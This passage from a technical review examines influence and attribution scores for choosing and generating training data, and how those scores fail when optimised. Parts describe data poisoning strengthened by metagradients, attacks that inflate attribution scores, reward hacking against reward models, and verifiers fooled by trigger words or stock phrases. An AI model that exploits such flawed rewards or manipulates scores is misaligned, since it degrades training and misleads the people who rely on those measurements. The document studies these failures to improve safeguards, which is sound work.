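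Gains were smaller for instruction tuning. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-2B after training on each selection.

| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All 270,679 examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen with metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

LESS ranks the pool with approximate scores and selects once, while the metagradient method uses exact derivatives and retrains between updates. Because the methods differ in both ways, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from exact derivatives. Deng and colleagues' experiments with looking a few steps ahead suggest that up-to-date scores matter too.

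The instruction-tuning runs also showed signs of overfitting. The method adjusts hundreds of thousands of counts to lower the loss on a handful of target examples, so some changes will help only on those examples. Engstrom and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose settings such as the number of rounds. The same optimisation can also make a model worse. In their experiments, it produced a stronger data-poisoning attack on an image classifier than earlier methods did.

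*DataRater* (2025) uses metagradients to train a separate network that scores data. Once trained, the network can rate examples it has never seen without another backward pass through a training run. This makes filtering a large corpus practical, but the ratings are predictions of an example's value rather than exact scores.

*Infusion* (2026) edits existing training examples instead of reweighting them, and uses influence functions to find edits that should shift the trained model's behaviour. Choosing an edit also requires the derivative of the example's training gradient with respect to its content.

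### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Influence scores take more computation in reinforcement learning because the training data include the model's own attempts, which change as it learns. In one of Zhu and colleagues' setups, generating a batch of attempts took 320 seconds, while the forward and backward passes took 36 seconds.

They avoid most of this computation by reusing old answers. Before training, the initial model answers every problem several times. To score a problem later, they compute the current model's policy gradient on those stored answers, weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the initial model. This estimate is reasonable while the two models remain similar, and a drift penalty during training helps keep them similar. But if the model learns a new way to solve a problem, the stored answers may not include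 it.

Zhu and colleagues then compress the gradients with random projections and score each problem by the cosine between its gradient and the average gradient of a validation set. When there are several validation sets, they rank the problems separately for each and add up the reciprocals of the ranks. A problem ranked first on one set and thousandth on another gets 1.001, while one ranked third on both gets 0.667. The rule therefore favours problems extremely useful for one goal over those fairly useful for all.

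Each training stage uses the top 10% of problems by score, and the next stage starts with new scores for the updated model. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The target tests are the two sets of mathematics problems on which the selection was meant to improve performance, and the last column averages four other mathematics tests.

| Problems used | Training steps | Target tests | Other tests |
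|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 68.0% | 27.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| Chosen by pass rate | 1,000 | 69.3% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by influence, in stages | 500 | 69.5% | 26.4% |
| Chosen by influence, in stages | 1,000 | 70.3% | 29.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report that their method needed 2.66 times fewer steps to match the performance of training on all the problems. That figure excludes the time to collect the initial answers and to compute gradients for the whole pool at every stage. They argue that other selection methods also need the initial answers. The pass-rate baseline, which selects problems by how often the model solves them, came within one percentage point of their method on the target tests.

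*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) uses attribution to score records of the model's recent attempts, removes those that appear harmful, and updates the model on the rest. The paper reports faster learning from less experience in its experiments. Filtering can save training computation or improve the update, but it can't save the computation already used to generate the discarded attempts.

### What the influence score adds

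A gain over an untrained model can come from the generated texts, the filters or a larger generator. To isolate the effect of the influence score, an experiment has to change only the score.

Fan and colleagues came close to this by replacing influence with three other measures of text quality. QuRating uses a language model's judgements of qualities such as expertise and educational value. The FineWeb-Edu measure favours texts that resemble a collection of educational web pages, and PRRC combines ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The averages below cover the six medical benchmarks. The second column leaves out MedQA because the influence score was computed on its test questions.

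| Feedback to the prompter | All six benchmarks | Without MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training on synthetic data | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| QuRating | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| PRRC | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Influence | 53.4 | 52.3 |

Influence outperformed the best alternative by 3.3 points, or 2.7 without MedQA. This is fairly good evidence that influence contains information that ordinary quality ratings miss. But Fan and colleagues report no run that keeps the validity checks and drops the feedback, so we can't tell how much the target would have gained from the 235-billion-parameter generator alone.

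They also drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples from their synthetic data and trained a model on each. A curve fitted to the subsets' influence scores explained 57% and 54% of the variation in test accuracy. Every subset came from the same generator and pool, so the generator's quality can't account for the link between influence and accuracy.

*INFUSER* includes a run without influence, in which the generator stays frozen and the solver trains as usual. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks for the 8B model. Each row except the last describes a single model.

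| Training for the solver | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.9 |
| Questions from a frozen 8B generator | 37.1 |
| Questions from a frozen 32B generator | 38.2 |
| The 800 science questions themselves | 38.6 |
| Questions from the influence-trained 8B generator, three runs | 38.5 |

The frozen 8B generator achieved about 70% of the gain without any influence scores. Training directly on the 800 questions did as well as the full method on average. One benchmark contains those questions, but the overlap raises the overall average by only about 0.1. The two methods were also close on about 9,000 other questions from the same source, where direct training scored 38.4% and *INFUSER* scored 39.2%. Keeping the questions out of training still leaves them usable as a test, though less so once the generator has learned from them.

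The 4B model gained even less from influence. Its average was 28.8 before training, 33.2 with the frozen generator and 33.5 with the influence-trained generator at the best of three learning rates. For the 8B model, only one of the three learning rates gave a clear improvement over the frozen generator. The average for OLMo-3-7B, an instruction-tuned model from another family, rose from 27.7 to 28.7 with the frozen generator and to 29.8 with the influence-trained one.

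Most of the 8B model's improvement was in mathematics and physics, where results varied widely between runs. Three runs of the full method scored 33.3, 32.9 and 28.3, while the frozen generator's single run scored 28.6. The lowest-scoring of the three had come to give short answers of about 800 tokens, and across six runs, answer length correlated almost perfectly with score. Influence may therefore have helped partly by keeping the solver's reasoning long.

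This variation also weakens the evidence for individual parts of the method. Replacing the Adam-based score with a plain gradient cosine lowered the mathematics and physics score to 28.0, and two simpler ways of normalising the rewards gave 28.1 and 28.8. *INFUSER* concludes that both components are necessary, but each variant had only one run, and one of the three runs of the full method ended at the same level as the variants.

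The measurement also needs enough examples. With only 100 or 200 science questions, the 4B solver did worse than it did with the frozen generator. Similarly, Fan and colleagues' average on the medical benchmarks was 46.7 when they computed influence on 100 random questions and 53.3 when they used 800. Choosing the 100 questions to cover a wide range of skills raised the average to 50.5.

The ablations in *INFUSER* use the same number of rounds, not the same amount of computation. For the 8B model, a round takes 2,761 seconds on eight H100 GPUs. Answering the 800 questions, computing their gradient, scoring the generated questions and updating the generator take 1,801 of those seconds. A run with a frozen generator skips these steps, so it could complete almost three times as many rounds in the same time.

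## How accurate the scores remain when they are optimised

The retraining tests behind the LDS remove random examples from a fixed dataset, whereas optimisation favours the examples with the highest scores. If a generator writes the data, the dataset also changes from round to round. An LDS near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring texts are the most useful.

### The best-scored example

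A high score can come from a large effect or a large error in the estimate, and picking the highest-scored example favours both. If scores and true effects are jointly normal with correlation r, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean, an example with score s has an expected true effect of rs. The highest of 100 independent standard normal values averages about 2.5, so the highest-scored of 100 examples has an expected true effect of about 2.5r.

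| Candidates | Expected top score | True effect at r = 0.96 | True effect at r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.41 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.70 | 0.96 |

Here r is the correlation between a candidate's score and its true effect. An r of 0.96 matches the LDS of MAGIC on ResNet-9, and 0.25 matches that of the best approximate method. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates at r = 0.25 has a smaller true effect, on average, than the highest-scoring of ten at r = 0.96. The top score also overstates the true effect: if scores equal the true effect plus an independent error, the top candidate's true effect is on average r² times its score, which is 92% of the score at r = 0.96 and 6% at r = 0.25.

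The LDS is only a proxy for r. Chen and colleagues show that the two agree if the effects of removing examples are additive and the LDS uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. The correlation between predicted and real changes over random subsets then equals the correlation between estimated and true scores over the examples. In real training, the effects are not quite additive.

The LDS also compares examples from a whole training set, whereas GRPO compares a few versions of one article, whose effects probably differ much less. At r = 0.96, independent errors have 8.5% as much variance as the true effects. If the versions of one article had only 5% of the overall variance in true effects, but errors of the same size, r within the group would be 0.61. (Exact scores are partly exempt from this calculation, because a policy gradient needs the derivative and not the effect of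 removal.)

### When searching harder makes things worse

In the normal model, a larger search always helps, even at low r. This is no longer true if a few errors are much more extreme than any true effect. Suppose one text in 10,000 has no effect but gets a score of 10, and every other score is exactly right. The correlation between scores and effects is still 0.995.

| Candidates | Chance that they include a flawed text | Expected true effect of the winner |
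|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | About 0 |

In a 2023 experiment, Leo Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in reward models, which are networks that learn from preference data to rate a language model's answers. They used one fixed reward model as the true reward and optimised a policy against imperfect proxies for it. The true reward at first rose in proportion to √K, then later fell. K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

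Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve as a selection among normal draws, much like the first table. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving the policy further risks over-optimisation. More data raises this ceiling slowly. For example, increasing pM from 1,000 to a million raises it by 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

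Attribution scores don't come from preference comparisons, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But they too are based on limited information, namely the test examples used in the measurement.

The proxy's own scores don't show that the decline has begun. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by having each pick the best of up to 405 answers. The model that gave its picks the highest scores made the worst picks, as measured by a separate reference reward model.

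### Noise and systematic error

Write the score of a text x as t(x) + b(x) + e, where t is the true effect, b is an error that depends on the text, and e is random noise with mean zero. The policy gradient then averages to

E[t(x) ∇log π(x)] + E[b(x) ∇log π(x)]

The noise averages to zero, so it makes individual updates less reliable and slows learning but doesn't push the updates in a consistent direction. The second term does push them in a consistent direction, because it makes texts with overrated features more likely in every round.

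GRPO removes any error that all the texts in a group share.

| Text | Advantage from true effects | All scores 10 too high | All scores doubled | Only A's score 4 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

A score can therefore get the size of every effect wrong and still work well as a reward, but overrating a single text in the group can make the worst version look best. Noise also weakens GRPO's updates, because it enlarges the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In a large group, this shrinks the useful part of each advantage to r times its normal size, so at r = 0.25 an equally reliable update needs about 16 times as many texts.

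Most of the experimental evidence comes from RLVR, where each reward is 0 or 1. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at rate ρ₋, and its errors are otherwise random, the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that learning slows when J is positive, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that, with a fixed drift penalty, the weaker signal also leads to a worse final policy.

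*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were inverted. But when a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

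The survey also reports that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because a group of eight correct answers normally causes no update, but reversing one reward gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

Influence scores have systematic errors that differ within a group, such as the biases towards large gradients and matching answer formats. *DRIFT* calls the first of these "gradient hacking". It selects from existing data, which contains a fixed number of examples that these biases favour, but a generator can write more of them.

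### Deliberate manipulation

Some companies may one day pay data providers according to attribution scores, which would give providers a reason to inflate their scores. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested a scheme that pays for the most influential examples. By making small changes to real images and texts, a provider could raise its share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of the original. One weakness of attribution scores is that they tend to be high for unusual examples.

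Other attribution methods have similar problems. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) raised the influence scores of chosen examples. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, did the same for memorization scores, which measure how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that when several participants train a model together, one participant could substantially raise its measured contribution without making the shared model less accurate.

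The attack in the last result worked against methods that measure how much each participant's data improves the model, so measuring effects more directly, as exact scores do, is evidently not a complete defence. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score, even though the generator has no intention to cheat. In the largest DPG run, that search used nearly 100,000 texts per round.

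### Scores that go out of date

A score is a derivative at the current dataset, and optimisation changes the dataset. Suppose the measurement is a parameter that starts at 0, and each copy of a text moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1.

| Copies in the dataset | Parameter after training | New score of each copy | Prediction from the first copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
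| 10 | 0.65 | 0.039 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.000003 | 10 |

The first copy's score of 0.10 does not indicate that the hundredth copy will be almost worthless. Seeing this requires computing new scores on the larger dataset. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also found, in fine-tuning experiments with invented facts, that redundant training data consistently made attribution methods less accurate.

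Thrush and colleagues compute new exact scores for every generator update, so the reward for a text falls once the generator writes many similar ones. *INFUSER* also rescores its questions as the solver learns. GRPO partly undoes this benefit because it rescales scores within each group, which hides a fall shared by the whole group.

Fan and colleagues score everything with one warmed-up copy of the target. That copy never trains on the later data, so a type of question doesn't score lower as it becomes more common. Their rubrics still became more varied during training, perhaps because the prompter trained for only one epoch, with a penalty for drift and a bonus for varied output.

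In the random subsets that Fan and colleagues drew from their synthetic data, accuracy rose with average influence but levelled off slightly among the highest-scoring subsets, which hints at diminishing returns. Random subsets don't reach the higher scores that an optimised dataset would have, so they can't show how accuracy changes there.

### Stand-ins for the real goal

The real goal often has no derivative, so a differentiable measurement has to be used instead. Under DPG, the measurement can improve without the goal improving, as in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, where the measurement kept improving after the behaviours had peaked. Exact scores don't prevent this, because they are computed for the measurement rather than the goal.

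*INFUSER* starts from an ideal version of the problem, in which the solver trains fully on the generator's questions and the generator's reward is the solver's accuracy on every question of the target kind. It then approximates full training with one update and the target distribution with 800 science questions. The solver's own reward is also an approximation, since the generator's answers may be wrong.

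The error from a small test set is easy to underestimate. Suppose the standard deviation of an example's effect across test questions is ten times the standard deviation of the average effect across examples. Scores from 100 questions then have a correlation of 0.71 with scores from unlimited questions, and 800 questions raise this to 0.94. If every round uses the same questions, the error is systematic, because a text that happens to suit them gets the same undeserved bonus each time. Drawing new questions for each round would turn most of this error into noise.

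The measurement can also leave out a property everyone takes for granted, such as readability, which is why DPG's smaller-weights experiment produced gibberish. A validity check or a drift penalty is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for either is mostly indirect. For example, Fan and colleagues' main experiments don't include a run with the influence reward but without the validity checks.

The choice of check matters too, because optimisation can exploit a check as easily as a score. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based checkers for mathematics were right at least 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. Language models used as judges more often make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Single symbols or stock opening phrases led one judge with 70 billion parameters to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average.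 For a generator, rejecting some good texts is usually safer than accepting bad ones.

### One target model and one training recipe

Each score is also specific to a model, optimiser and length of training. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments with bad advice about cars, scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. With these correlations, the selection calculation, which assumes normal distributions, implies that the best-scored of 100 examples for one model would have an expected effect of only 0.8 to 1.5 standard deviations on another, compared with 2.5 on the model used to compute the scores.

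Effects can still transfer between models when the goal is broad, as those of DPG's language data did between two versions of Llama. Fan and colleagues trained a prompter for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it to make data for the 4-billion and 14-billion versions, and both improved on most tests. But they compared these models only with the untrained and the standard instruction-tuned versions. A frozen prompter might have produced much of the gain, because the texts came from a far larger generator.

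### Checks for an optimised score

Someone who uses attribution scores as rewards could run the following checks.

1. **Compare predicted and real changes at intervals.** Before an update, multiply each text's score by the change in its probability ratio and add up the results. This predicts how much the measurement should improve. Then generate new texts for the same prompts, retrain the target and compare. If the real improvement is consistently much smaller, the updates are too large or the scores are out of date.
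2. **Test the top of the ranking.** Retrain with the top-scored tenth of the texts removed, and again with a random tenth removed. If the difference between the two is about as large as the variation between training runs, it takes around 16 runs of each kind to detect it reliably.
3. **Measure something the reward never used.** This should include new examples of the target task and the real goal, such as accuracy. DPG already trains a fresh target in every round, so testing it before discarding it adds little computation. *DRIFT* also reports results for four benchmarks from outside its validation tasks, which would reveal a gain that came at the expense of other abilities.
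4. **Change the seed, the model and the recipe.** The final dataset should work with new initial parameters or a new data order, and for as many steps as the real training run will take. If other models will train on the data, at least one from another family belongs in the test.
5. **Read samples from every stage.** The collapse into repeated phrases under the fastText reward was obvious from a single sample. Reading won't reveal a hidden effect like the "67" image.
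6. **Try a cheaper reward with the same total computation.** Candidates include a frozen generator, similarity to the target texts, a quality rating and a one-step gradient cosine. *DATE-LM* found that no attribution method was best on all its tasks and that simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, so an expensive score has to earn its place on the task at hand.
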